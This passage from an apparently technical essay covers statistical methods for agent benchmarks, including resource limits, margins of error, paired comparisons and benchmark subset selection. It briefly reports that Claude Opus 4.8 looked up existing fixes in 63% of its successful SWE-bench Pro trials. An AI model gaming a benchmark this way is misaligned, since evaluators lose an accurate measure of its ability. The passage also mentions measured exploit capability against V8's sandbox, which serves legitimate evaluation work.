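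The first increases in resources mostly prevented crashes. Allowing each task up to three times its specified resources cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, while the score rose by an amount that chance could explain (p = 0.40). ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) reports that increases beyond that point helped agents solve tasks they otherwise couldn't. An agent that loads a huge dataset all at once may pass only under a loose limit, while one that processes the data in pieces passes under either. A tight limit therefore partly tests whether an agent uses resources efficiently, which is reasonable if the evaluator intends it.

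Terminal-Bench has since adopted Anthropic's method. For version 4.0, it ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose limits on time, processors and memory that did not affect the results. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, and those that remain are mostly refusals and replies that exceeded the token limit.

Time limits raise a different problem, because results then also depend on how fast the model's host responds. ExploitGym, a larger exploit benchmark, normally gives each agent two hours. Lee and Brumley note that some models completed about eight times as many turns as others in that time. In their own trials, Gemini 3.1 Pro took nearly four hours on average to reach the faulty code and GPT-5.5 took 20 minutes, although Gemini used only a little over twice as many turns (144 versus 62). A few very slow trials probably inflate Gemini's average, but a two-hour limit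 would still have penalized it for delays unrelated to its skill.

This is why Lee and Brumley limit turns instead. A turn limit isn't neutral either, since some models write about three times as much per turn as others. A spending limit would favour cheap models. That may be what a buyer wants, but it makes the results a weaker measure of the most a model can do.

Internet access can matter more than any of these limits. Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent, checked transcripts from SWE-bench Pro and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the existing fix in 63% of its successful trials. When Cursor hid the version history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The drop for Claude Opus 4.8 was much smaller than the share of fixes it had looked up, so it could apparently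 solve most of those tasks on its own.

### Scores as a curve over the budget

An agent's score under a limit on turns, tokens or money is one point on a curve that plots the share of tasks it solves against the budget allowed. If the curve is steep at the limit, a larger budget would probably raise the score, while a flat curve means that the agent has stopped making progress.

With a limit of 300 turns, Claude Mythos Preview reached full control of V8 without nudges on 18 vulnerabilities, while GPT-5.5 scored zero in the same scaffold. Mythos Preview typically got there between turns 110 and 200, so with a limit of 100 turns it would have succeeded on hardly any of the 18, and the two models' results would have looked much alike. A reader who saw results at only one of these limits could not tell that the gap opens between them.

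The curve may still be rising at 300 turns. Getting past V8's sandbox, a barrier around part of its memory, is one step below full control. Claude Mythos Preview's successful trials reached that step at turn 206 on average, with a standard deviation of 67, so the 300-turn limit probably cut off some trials shortly before they would have succeeded. Lee and Brumley expect more turns to help the public models little, partly because, they say, each step takes about ten times as many turns as the last. But in their own counts, Claude Mythos Preview completed early steps by turns 40 and 60 and reached full control by turn 200, a much smaller increase than tenfold per step.

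Evaluators can get most of the curve from one set of long trials by recording when each success happened. The result is only approximate if the agent knows its limit. ExploitBench tells agents how many turns they have, and an agent with 100 turns might skip exploration that makes sense with 300.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gives agents very large token budgets on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must carry out a chain of attack steps. The score is the average number of steps completed. For one range, Epoch AI used only results from runs with 100 million tokens, except for the older model GPT-4o. It kept GPT-4o's result from a budget of 10 million tokens because the model's progress had stopped far below that limit. Epoch AI could know this only from the curve of steps completed against tokens used. Extra tokens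 also made almost no difference in METR's test of Claude Code.

Comparing models at the same budget instead of the same number of attempts can reverse their ranking. On CWE-bench, one attempt with Claude Opus 5.5 costs $1.85 and succeeds 67.1% of the time. Four attempts with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.16 and include a success on 73.6% of tasks. Four attempts with Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $7.40 per task and raise its success rate to 79.2%, but nobody has reported DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate at that budget. At low budgets, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is the better choice for a buyer who can check which attempts succeeded.

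### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, observers disagreed about whether Claude Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that they disagreed partly because the name "Claude Mythos Preview" referred to both an early internal checkpoint, saved partway through development, and the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to selected organizations on 7 April. Some published evaluations used the early checkpoint, which was very close to GPT-5.5, so people who called the two models equal were right about that version.

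On Epoch AI's index, the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend in security skills, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. On Cooling Tower, one of the UK institute's cyber ranges, the April version completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, and no other model completed it.

Easy benchmarks and small samples added to the confusion. On the easy benchmarks, both models scored near the maximum, which left little room for a difference to show. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that "Mythos" completed a 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. A difference of one run is too small to show which model is better, and the name "Mythos" doesn't identify the version tested.

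A host may also switch models without the evaluator's knowledge, for example by sending requests that a safety filter flags to a different model. ExploitBench compares the model named in each response with the one requested, and Lee and Brumley exclude trials with a mismatch.

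## How many tasks it takes to tell two agents apart

The worse of two agents can score higher by luck, even when both run under identical conditions on the same tasks. A benchmark contains only some of the tasks its developers could have written, and a different selection would have given each agent a slightly different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool of similar tasks. An agent's true pass rate p is the share of that pool it would solve, and its benchmark score is an estimate of p.

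### The margin of error on a pass rate

Under pass-or-fail grading, the result on a random task is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its variance, the average squared distance from p, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The variances of independent results add up, so the number of passes on n tasks has variance np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n to get the score divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the *standard error*:

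SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

When n is large, about 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of p, which gives the usual 95% margin.

| Tasks | Margin at a 50% pass rate | Margin at a 90% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | ±21 points | ±13 points |
| 50 | ±14 | ±8 |
| 120 | ±9 | ±5 |
| 500 | ±4 | ±3 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) examines eight agent benchmarks with 45 to 307 tasks each. At a 50% pass rate, the margin of error is about ±15 points for the smallest benchmark and ±6 for the largest.

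### Small samples and scores near 0 or 100%

The 1.96 rule is an approximation for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) checked it by simulating benchmarks with known pass rates. With 100 questions, the "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often.

The normal approximation clearly fails for scores near 0% or 100%. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score on 35 Cybench challenges gives a standard error of zero, as if the model were certain to solve every similar challenge. An agent that solves 2 of 22 tasks gets a 95% interval from −3% to 21%, which includes impossible negative scores.

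The Wilson interval avoids both problems. With z = 1.96 and an observed rate p, it runs between

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

This gives 90% to 100% for the perfect Cybench score and 2.5% to 28% for the agent with 2 of 22. A Bayesian method that starts by treating every pass rate as equally likely gives almost the same lower limit for the Cybench score. A bootstrap gives no range for that score, because every resample of 35 passes is also 35 passes.

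Miller recommends the ordinary standard error for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues would use the Wilson or Bayesian interval at any size, since neither does worse than the standard error on large benchmarks and both take only a line or two of code. Their advice seems right for agent benchmarks, since few of them are large.

### Tasks from the same project

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. If an agent misunderstands how a project works, it will probably miss several of that project's flaws, so the second and third flaw add less information than the first. With m tasks per project and a correlation ρ between results within a project, the effective number of tasks is

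n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

EVMbench's 120 vulnerabilities come from 40 projects, an average of three per project. If ρ were 0.3, they would carry as much information as 120/1.6 = 75 independent vulnerabilities, and the margin at a 50% detection rate would grow from ±9 points to ±11. At ρ = 1, the effective number would be 40, the number of projects. The formula assumes groups of equal size, but Miller gives a general version that estimates the correction directly from the results.

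The correction for grouped questions can be large or negligible. In Miller's measurements on Anthropic models, it tripled the standard error for DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, so DROP's 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. For RACE-H, another reading test, it raised the standard error by 10%. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of 84 game-programming tasks built on 11 shared game worlds, recalculated its intervals with tasks grouped by world, and no conclusion about its leaderboard changed. Bowyer and colleagues found that even corrected intervals tend to be too narrow when there are few groups.

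### Repeated trials

Running each task several times reduces the noise on that task, but it doesn't add tasks. With T trials on each of n tasks, the variance of the score is

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

Here σ_b² is the variance between tasks, which arises because some tasks are harder than others, and σ_w² is the variance between trials of the same task. Running more trials of each task shrinks only the second term.

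Suppose, as in an example from Miller, that an agent's chances of success on different tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With 89 tasks, as in Terminal-Bench 2.0, one trial per task gives a margin of ±10.4 points, and five trials per task, or 445 in total, give ±7.1. Even unlimited trials on the same tasks would leave ±6.0. Running 445 trials on 445 different tasks would give ±4.6.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* that an evaluator with a fixed budget should run every available task before adding trials. They also measured the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the total variance that lies between tasks and so would remain even after unlimited trials. The correlation was 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest level of GAIA, a test of general assistants, so extra trials could narrow the margin of error by at most 12%. For GPT-4o on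 the hardest level it was 0.30, and extra trials could narrow the margin by up to 45%.

One formula in the same paper divides by nT as if all trials were independent. Miller warns against this because it treats repeated attempts at one task as new tasks. Repeating tasks can do little to help tell agents apart. *OpenGameEval* ran every model 16 times on each of its 84 tasks, but it could reliably detect only true differences of at least 9.2 points between a typical pair of models.

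Repeated trials are the right way to test whether a change to an agent improved its score on a fixed set of tasks, because only the variation between runs matters in that case. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs on SWE-bench Verified. With that much variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each version, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

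Repeated runs vary even at temperature 0, which should make a model always pick its most likely next token. In one example from Bjarnason and colleagues, the model Qwen3-32B was given the same task twice, to add a method to a class in the web framework Django. Its reasoning was identical in both runs for 93 tokens. In one run it then searched a single file and put the method in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole folder and succeeded.

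This noise often comes from a minority of tasks or from borderline ones. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one coding configuration five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. The overall effect can be small. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) found a standard deviation of about one point between runs and no change in the models' ranking.

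### Comparing two agents task by task

An evaluator who has both agents' results on the same tasks can learn much more by comparing them task by task than by comparing two margins of error. Suppose that on 120 tasks, agent A alone solves 12, agent B alone solves 6, and they get the same result on the other 102. A leads by 6 tasks, or 5 percentage points.

The 102 shared results don't help to decide which agent is better. If the agents were equally good, each of the 18 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance of a given agent winning at least 12 of them would be 11.9%. Doubling this to allow for a lead by either agent gives p ≈ 0.24, the probability that equally good agents would produce a split at least this uneven. This calculation is the exact McNemar test. By convention, researchers call a difference *statistically significant* when p is below 0.05.

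The 95% interval for A's lead is 5 ± 7 points. Without pairing, and with both scores near 50%, it would be 5 ± 13 points. Pairing narrows the interval because the agents mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so much of the luck in the choice of tasks affects both scores equally.

To settle a true difference of this size, the evaluator needs more tasks. If the proportions stayed exactly the same, A's lead would become significant at about 230 tasks, according to a formula in Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*. But the observed lead also varies by chance, and about half the time it would fall short. A common target is an 80% chance of detecting the difference, for which Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives

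N = 7.85 × (d − δ²)/δ²

Here δ is the true difference and d is the share of tasks on which the agents disagree. With δ = 0.05 and d = 0.15, N is about 463, almost four times the original 120.

| True difference | Tasks needed if agents disagree on 15% | If they disagree on 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 110 | 230 |
| 5 points | 460 | 930 |
| 2 points | 2,900 | 5,900 |
| 1 point | 11,800 | 23,500 |

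Kotawala found that three of five common sample-size formulas and tools give half the correct number of tasks if the user adjusts for pairing in the most obvious way.

### The smallest gap a benchmark can reveal

The exact test also sets a minimum lead. If every task on which the agents disagree favours the same agent, five such tasks give p = 0.06 and six give p = 0.03. An agent therefore needs a lead of at least six tasks, or 6/n on a benchmark of n tasks, for the difference to be significant at the 0.05 level. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) points this out and calculates the minimum for benchmarks from HAL, Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard. It also uses the agents' actual disagreements to estimate what true difference an evaluator would detect 80% of the time.

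| Benchmark | Tasks | Smallest significant lead | Difference detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 33 | 18.2 points | 22.8 points |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 48 | 12.5 | 20.7 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 12.0 | 30.2 |
| GAIA | 165 | 3.6 | 13.3 |
| USACO | 307 | 2.0 | 6.6 |

On AssistantBench, the best and worst agents are only 15.2 points apart, which is too small a gap to distinguish any two of them. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the best run cost $170.78 and solved seven more tasks than a run that cost $34.16, but the difference was not significant. A buyer can't tell from this benchmark whether paying five times as much gets a better agent.

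That doesn't show that the two agents are equally good. Srinivasan and Menzies could show for only 4.8% of pairs on this benchmark that the true difference was probably within 10 points either way. A larger test might well show that the expensive agent is much better.

Dropping the tasks that every agent solves makes gaps look larger but adds no information. The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified all solve the same 285 of its 500 tasks and all fail the same 51. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty on the 209 tasks that some but not all of the top twenty solved, the spread in scores grew from 8.8 points to 18.7. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs differed significantly before or after the change, because the paired test already excludes tasks on which both agents had the same result.

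On SWE-bench's much larger Test split, with 2,294 tasks, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs of agents differed significantly. The extra tasks helped distinguish the agents, but their scores also ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, so the typical gap between neighbours was much wider.

### The Terminal-Bench 2.0 ranking

A leaderboard allows many comparisons between agents, and some differences will look significant by chance. A 2026 forum post analysed 52,104 trials on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and compared all 325 pairs of agents, which implies 26 agents. If all of them were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about 16 false differences.

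The post's author used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × i/325, where i is its position in the list. The pair with that p-value and all pairs before it count as different. The correction aims to keep the share of reported differences that are false to no more than about 5% on average. This guarantee is weaker when comparisons share agents and tasks, as they do on any leaderboard. The Holm correction is stricter and limits the chance of any false difference to 5%. Among the top thirty agents on SWE-bench Verified, Liu and colleagues found significant differences in 194 of 435 pairs without a correction and in 41 with Holm's.

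After the correction, 24 of the 25 neighbouring pairs on Terminal-Bench 2.0 were indistinguishable. The leaderboard is still useful for telling strong agents from weak ones, since 77% of all pairs differed. The post calls the remaining 23% "statistically equivalent", which overstates the result for the same reason as before.

The author resampled whole tasks, keeping each task's trials together. Treating all the trials as independent would have made the intervals half as wide. This roughly matches the clustering formula, which gives an interval 1.7 to 2.0 times as wide as one that assumes independence, based on five trials per task and the post's reported correlations of 0.5 to 0.8 between trials of the same task.

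A forum post is modest evidence by itself, but a separate study reached the same conclusion about the top of the table. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) used 61 submissions to Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found no significant difference in any of the 45 pairs among the top ten. The correction is not the main reason for such ties, because on SWE-bench Verified no neighbouring pair in the top thirty came close to a significant difference even without a correction.

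The newer Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI at 83.4% ± 2.2. Even 445 fully independent trials would give a 95% margin of ±3.5 points, so the listed margin probably covers only variation between runs on these 89 tasks. With the correlations from the forum post, a margin that also covered the choice of tasks would be about ±6 or ±7 points. Version 3.0 had only 74 tasks at its release, and Terminal-Bench reported its top two agents at 34.4% and 33.8%, a difference of less than half a task.

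### Errors that more tasks do not remove

These margins cover chance variation from drawing tasks from a pool and running the agent. They don't account for an unsuitable pool or incorrect grades. When Wang and colleagues removed flawed tasks from SWE-bench Verified, measured performance rose by almost ten points, more than twice the ±4 margin for 500 tasks.

Grading errors can also be larger than the gaps between agents' scores. Dong and colleagues used results from stricter tests of patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, which rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches. This rejection rate varied between agents by about 2 points more than chance would explain, while neighbouring agents' scores were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

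The scaffold is a further source of error when the aim is to rank models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates how well a benchmark's ranking would hold up under new tasks and scaffolds, on a scale from 0 to 1. As the number of tasks grows without limit, this reliability approaches

σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MA²/n_a)

Here σ_M² is the variance between models, σ_MA² is the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better than others, and n_a is the number of scaffolds. The limit doesn't depend on the number of tasks, so only adding scaffolds can raise it. On HAL's benchmarks, which mostly use two or three scaffolds each, even adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking by at most 0.097.

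## Replacing a full benchmark with a smaller set of tasks

Running more tasks and trials makes a score more precise but costs more. Ndzomga reports that one run of the 50 tasks in SWE-bench Verified Mini costs a median of $163 on HAL, Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard. A single task cost from $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1 at high reasoning effort. A run of GAIA, which has 165 tasks, cost a median of $140 and a maximum of $2,829. These figures are for one trial per task, so five trials would cost about five times as much.

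The time a benchmark takes can matter as much as its cost. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. The agent's developers test it on 519 questions, which takes about three hours, and they need new results whenever they change the model, prompts or tools.

### The mid-range difficulty filter

Ndzomga proposes shrinking an agent benchmark by running new agents only on the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents solved.

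The reason comes from *item response theory*, a way of modelling test results by the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of each question. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, an agent with ability θ passes a task of difficulty β with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore passes half of the time. Let x be the result, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The log-likelihood of that result is x ln p + (1 − x) ln(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to θ simplifies to x − p. The variance of this derivative is the *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely a result pins down the agent's ability:

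I = p(1 − p)

A task's information is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and zero if the agent is certain to pass or fail. Ndzomga chose a band of 30–70% before looking at the results, because the aim was to cut benchmarks roughly in half. A wider band would be justified on theory alone, since information falls to half its maximum at pass rates of about 15% and 85%. In a later check, a band of 10–90% preserved rankings almost perfectly but removed only about 30% of the tasks.

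### A ten-task example

Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks and three new agents take all of them. A 1 marks a pass.

| Task | Share of earlier agents that solved it | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 80% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 65% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 55% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 35% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 20% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
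| 10 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score on all ten | | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Score on tasks 4–7 | | 100% | 75% | 25% |

The filter keeps tasks 4 to 7. The agents rank in the same order on those four tasks as on all ten, but A gains 20 points, B gains 15, and C loses 15. No single correction, such as subtracting 15 points from every agent's score, would recover the full scores.

### Measuring how well a subset works

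Two statistics measure how closely a subset's ranking of agents matches the full benchmark's. *Spearman's ρ* is the correlation between the two sets of ranks. If there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σdᵢ²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of agents and dᵢ is the difference between agent i's two ranks. *Kendall's τ* is the share of agent pairs that the subset orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. Both are 1 for identical rankings. If a subset swaps two neighbours among five agents, ρ is 0.90, and τ is 0.80 because one of the ten pairs is wrong.

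*R²* measures whether the subset predicts the full scores themselves:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is an agent's full score, ŷᵢ is the prediction, and ȳ is the average full score. Perfect predictions give 1, and guessing the average for every agent gives 0. In the ten-task example, using the subset percentages as predictions gives 1 − 850/800, or about −0.06. The subset ranks the agents perfectly, but its percentages predict their full scores slightly worse than guessing 60% for every agent.

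Ndzomga used earlier agents' results to fit a formula that converts an agent's results on the subset into a predicted full score. This gave the predictions a better chance of being accurate than using the raw subset percentage.

### Results on eight benchmarks

The study covers Terminal-Bench 2.0 and seven of HAL's benchmarks, with 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Seven of the eight benchmarks had enough mid-range tasks, and on those the filter removed 44–70% of the tasks. It cut Terminal-Bench from 89 tasks to 39 and SWE-bench Verified Mini from 50 to 21. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, this would save about $95 of the median cost of $163, assuming the dropped tasks cost as much as the others.

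Ndzomga always selected the tasks without using results from the agents under test, and varied how different those agents were from the earlier ones.

| Agents under test | ρ | τ | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, same scaffold as the earlier agents | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| One at a time, any scaffold | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Each new submission, in order of date | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| All agents with a scaffold not seen before | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
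| A random fifth of the agents | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.54 |

Rankings stayed accurate in every test, but score predictions were much less accurate in the last three. The table makes the results look somewhat better than they are, because it uses the best-performing selection method for each benchmark. The mid-range filter alone averages a ρ of 0.94 on the seven benchmarks suited to it.

The lowest R² is odd, since a random split introduces no new kind of agent. A likely explanation is that most of these benchmarks have only 13 to 38 agents, so a fifth of them is about 3 to 8 agents, and R² is very unstable in groups that small. The R² of 0.65 for unseen scaffolds is better evidence that score prediction fails when agents change.

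Scores may be harder to recover than rankings because a subset's errors tend to move most agents' scores in the same direction. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies why a random subset usually estimates scores well but is occasionally far off. Models have similar designs and training data, so they tend to find the same tasks hard. If a subset happens to be easier than the full benchmark, most scores rise together, and testing more models doesn't average this error away. The paper analyses only errors in scores, but a shift shared by all agents wouldn't change their order, so it should affect predicted scores much more than rankings.

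The correlations are also high partly because Ndzomga compared each agent's score on the subset with its full score from the same run. The subset contains 30–56% of the benchmark's tasks, so some agreement is automatic, and a lucky pass on one of those tasks raises both scores. An evaluator who ran the subset again would probably see a somewhat lower correlation.

### Random and greedy selection

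Ndzomga compared the filter with random and greedy selection of the same number of tasks. Greedy selection adds one task at a time, choosing whichever most improves the prediction of earlier agents' scores. The table gives ρ averaged over the tests and, for random selection, the worst single result from 100 draws per test.

| Benchmark | Mid-range | Greedy | Random, average | Random, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
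| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.980 | 0.988 | 0.980 | 0.962 |
| GAIA | 0.946 | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.872 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 0.944 | 0.834 | 0.860 | 0.708 |
| USACO | 0.938 | 0.886 | 0.924 | 0.700 |
| Online Mind2Web | 0.921 | 0.612 | 0.808 | 0.543 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.920 | 0.881 | 0.903 | 0.695 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.901 | 0.869 | 0.780 | 0.588 |
| SciCode | 0.736 | 0.753 | 0.364 | −0.189 |

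Greedy selection can overfit to quirks of the earlier agents, which probably explains its poor result on Online Mind2Web. Random selection is often fine, but an evaluator draws only one subset and can't tell whether it is a bad one. The worst-draw column overstates this risk because it shows the worst of hundreds of draws.

The filter loses its advantage on Terminal-Bench, where a random draw of tasks ranks agents just as well. Terminal-Bench has by far the best data, with 101 agents and five trials per task. The filter seems most useful on benchmarks where many tasks barely separate stronger agents from weaker ones.

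Much of the filter's benefit comes from dropping the hardest tasks. Keeping only the easiest tasks gave an average ρ of 0.89 over all eight benchmarks, close to 0.91 for the filter, partly because the two methods often chose the same tasks. Keeping only the hardest tasks gave 0.64, since agents that fail nearly everything can't be ranked.

### Errors among close rivals

A τ of 0.80, the lowest in the protocol table, means that the subset orders 90% of agent pairs correctly. Whether that is good enough depends on which pairs are wrong. Suppose a subset ranks 20 agents but swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list. Ten of the 19 neighbouring pairs are wrong, including the top two agents, but τ is still 0.89 because the other 180 pairs are right.

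Ndzomga's averages don't show which agents were ranked in the wrong order, but most of the errors are almost certainly between agents with similar scores. One or two tasks can reverse a 2-point lead, whereas a subset is unlikely to reverse a 40-point lead. This fits the results of She and Lin, who compared many versions of similar agents, which probably score close together. With 100 of the 519 questions, their chosen method estimated the full score to within 2.65 points on average, but τ was only 0.77, so more than one pair in ten was in the wrong order.

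Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed public results as if the evaluator had stopped early. A comparison could be decided only if the results so far clearly favored one side and the completed tasks covered every group, such as every software project, in proportion. With a quarter of SWE-bench Verified's tasks, this rule seldom picked the wrong winner, but it left 94% of comparisons undecided. Deciding at least three-quarters of the comparisons took 90% of the tasks. On AppWorld, which tests agents that operate apps, it took 15%.

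The strict coverage requirement explains some of the delay on SWE-bench Verified, where requiring a larger lead made no difference. On SWE-bench Lite, requiring a larger lead greatly reduced the share of tasks needed. When any lead counted, even 95% of the tasks left too many pairs of agents undecided, but 55% was enough to decide whether one agent led by more than 5 points, and 35% was enough for a lead of more than 10 points.

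The mid-range filter can drop tasks that are more useful for comparing strong agents than the ones it keeps. It selects tasks by the average pass rate of earlier agents, whereas the p in the information formula is the chance that the agent under test passes. Suppose an average agent passes one task 50% of the time and a strong agent passes it 90% of the time. For the strong agent, that task's information is only 0.09. If the average agent passes a second task 10% of the time, the strong agent has a 50% chance of passing it under the Rasch model, so its information is 0.25. The filter drops the second task, although it provides nearly three times as much information about the strong agent as the first.

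Adding a fourth agent, D, to the ten-task example shows this. D solves only tasks 1 to 7, so it scores 70% on the full benchmark, compared with A's 80%. Both score 100% on the four mid-range tasks because the filter removed the only task on which they differ.

Filtering is therefore reasonable for sorting a large group of agents into strong, middling and weak. To choose between the best two, an evaluator should run both on the full benchmark, or at least add the harder tasks to the filtered set. Even then, the difference between their scores may be within sampling error.

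### Where the filter fails

The filter works only if a benchmark has enough tasks of medium difficulty. SciCode, a test of scientific programming, has 65 tasks, but only four fall in the band. Four pass-or-fail tasks allow only five different scores, so many of the 24 agents tested on it must tie. If fewer than 10% of tasks fall in the band, Ndzomga suggests widening it to 25–75% and then to 15–85%.

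The tasks that fall in the band also change as agents improve. Terminal-Bench 2.0 went from 50 agents to 101 in three and a half months, and the filter still ranked the new agents well, but Ndzomga warns that a large jump in ability could quickly make a selection obsolete. The best agents now solve about 97% of SWE-bench Verified, so they would probably get nearly full marks on tasks that half of the 2025 agents failed.

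Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark occasionally and choosing new tasks if ρ falls below 0.75. That threshold seems too lenient for a method that normally achieves more than 0.9. The method also requires full results from five to ten agents to start, and from closer to 15 for a stable selection, so a lab that plans to test only a few agents may save nothing.

The evidence on new scaffolds is limited because 23 of the 33 scaffolds come from Terminal-Bench. Each HAL benchmark in the study has only two, so testing on an unseen scaffold often meant selecting tasks using results from one scaffold and ranking agents that used the other. Most HAL results also come from a single trial per task. Some models perform much better with one scaffold than another, so rankings might be less accurate across a wider range of scaffolds.

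Finally, a task can matter even if it doesn't help rank agents. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a benchmark with 28 tasks that at least 95% of the tested entries pass. Of these, 26 test whether an agent resists unsafe pressure or reports misconduct. A filter that keeps only tasks with mid-range pass rates would drop all 28, even though a buyer would want to know if an agent failed one.

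### Other ways to choose a subset

Most other methods are designed to estimate the score on the full benchmark. Anchor Points groups tasks on which earlier models had similar results and runs one task from each group. tinyBenchmarks does something similar with item response theory. *MINCE* (2026) reports that the 100 questions in tinyBenchmarks were chosen using results from about 300 models, far more than most agent benchmarks have.

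Ling and colleagues propose BestRand, which runs a few cheap models on a pool of tasks and draws many random subsets of that pool. It keeps the subset on which the models' scores best match their scores on the whole pool. The table gives the average error in percentage points on ten agent benchmarks.

| Method | 10% of tasks | 20% of tasks | 50% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor Points | 7.84 | 7.19 | 5.34 |
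| tinyBenchmarks | 5.96 | 3.80 | 2.27 |
| Random | 5.48 | 3.65 | 1.82 |
| BestRand | 4.82 | 3.14 | 1.56 |

Plain random selection beats both older methods here, and BestRand improves on random selection only modestly. BestRand's main benefit is avoiding most of the rare, very bad draws.

Elaborate methods can do worse than random sampling when new models are better than all the earlier ones. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, using 50 questions per model. When new models resembled the earlier ones, the best method had an average error of 2.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the plain average of a random sample. When the new models were all stronger, the same method's error rose to 12.8 points, while the random sample's was 4.6. Only one method still beat random sampling, with an error of 4.0. These were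 not agent benchmarks, but agent leaderboards also exist largely to test models stronger than the earlier ones.

*Adaptive testing* addresses the filter's weakness at the top by choosing each task based on the agent's results so far. Under the Rasch model, it picks the remaining task for which the agent's predicted chance of passing is closest to 50%. In She and Lin's study, a more flexible version estimated the full score to within 1.03 points from 200 of the 519 questions, compared with 1.79 for random sampling. She and Lin nevertheless adopted a fixed subset spread evenly over the range of difficulty, with an error of about 1.4 points. A fixed subset is simpler to run, lets questions run in parallel, and allows two versions to be compared question by question.

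*Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects tasks for testing coding agents, using records of what an agent did on each task. The method groups the tasks by past outcome, then picks those with the most typical runs in each group. With 10% of the tasks, the median error stays below 5 points and the token cost falls by about 90%. A subset this accurate would reveal a serious fault in a new version of an agent, but could easily miss a 2-point decline.

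An evaluator who wants to rank models across many kinds of work can take a few tasks from each of several benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* projects that running about 14 tasks from each of HAL's nine benchmarks would cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set, and that the rankings would be only slightly less reliable.

### Reporting a reduced score

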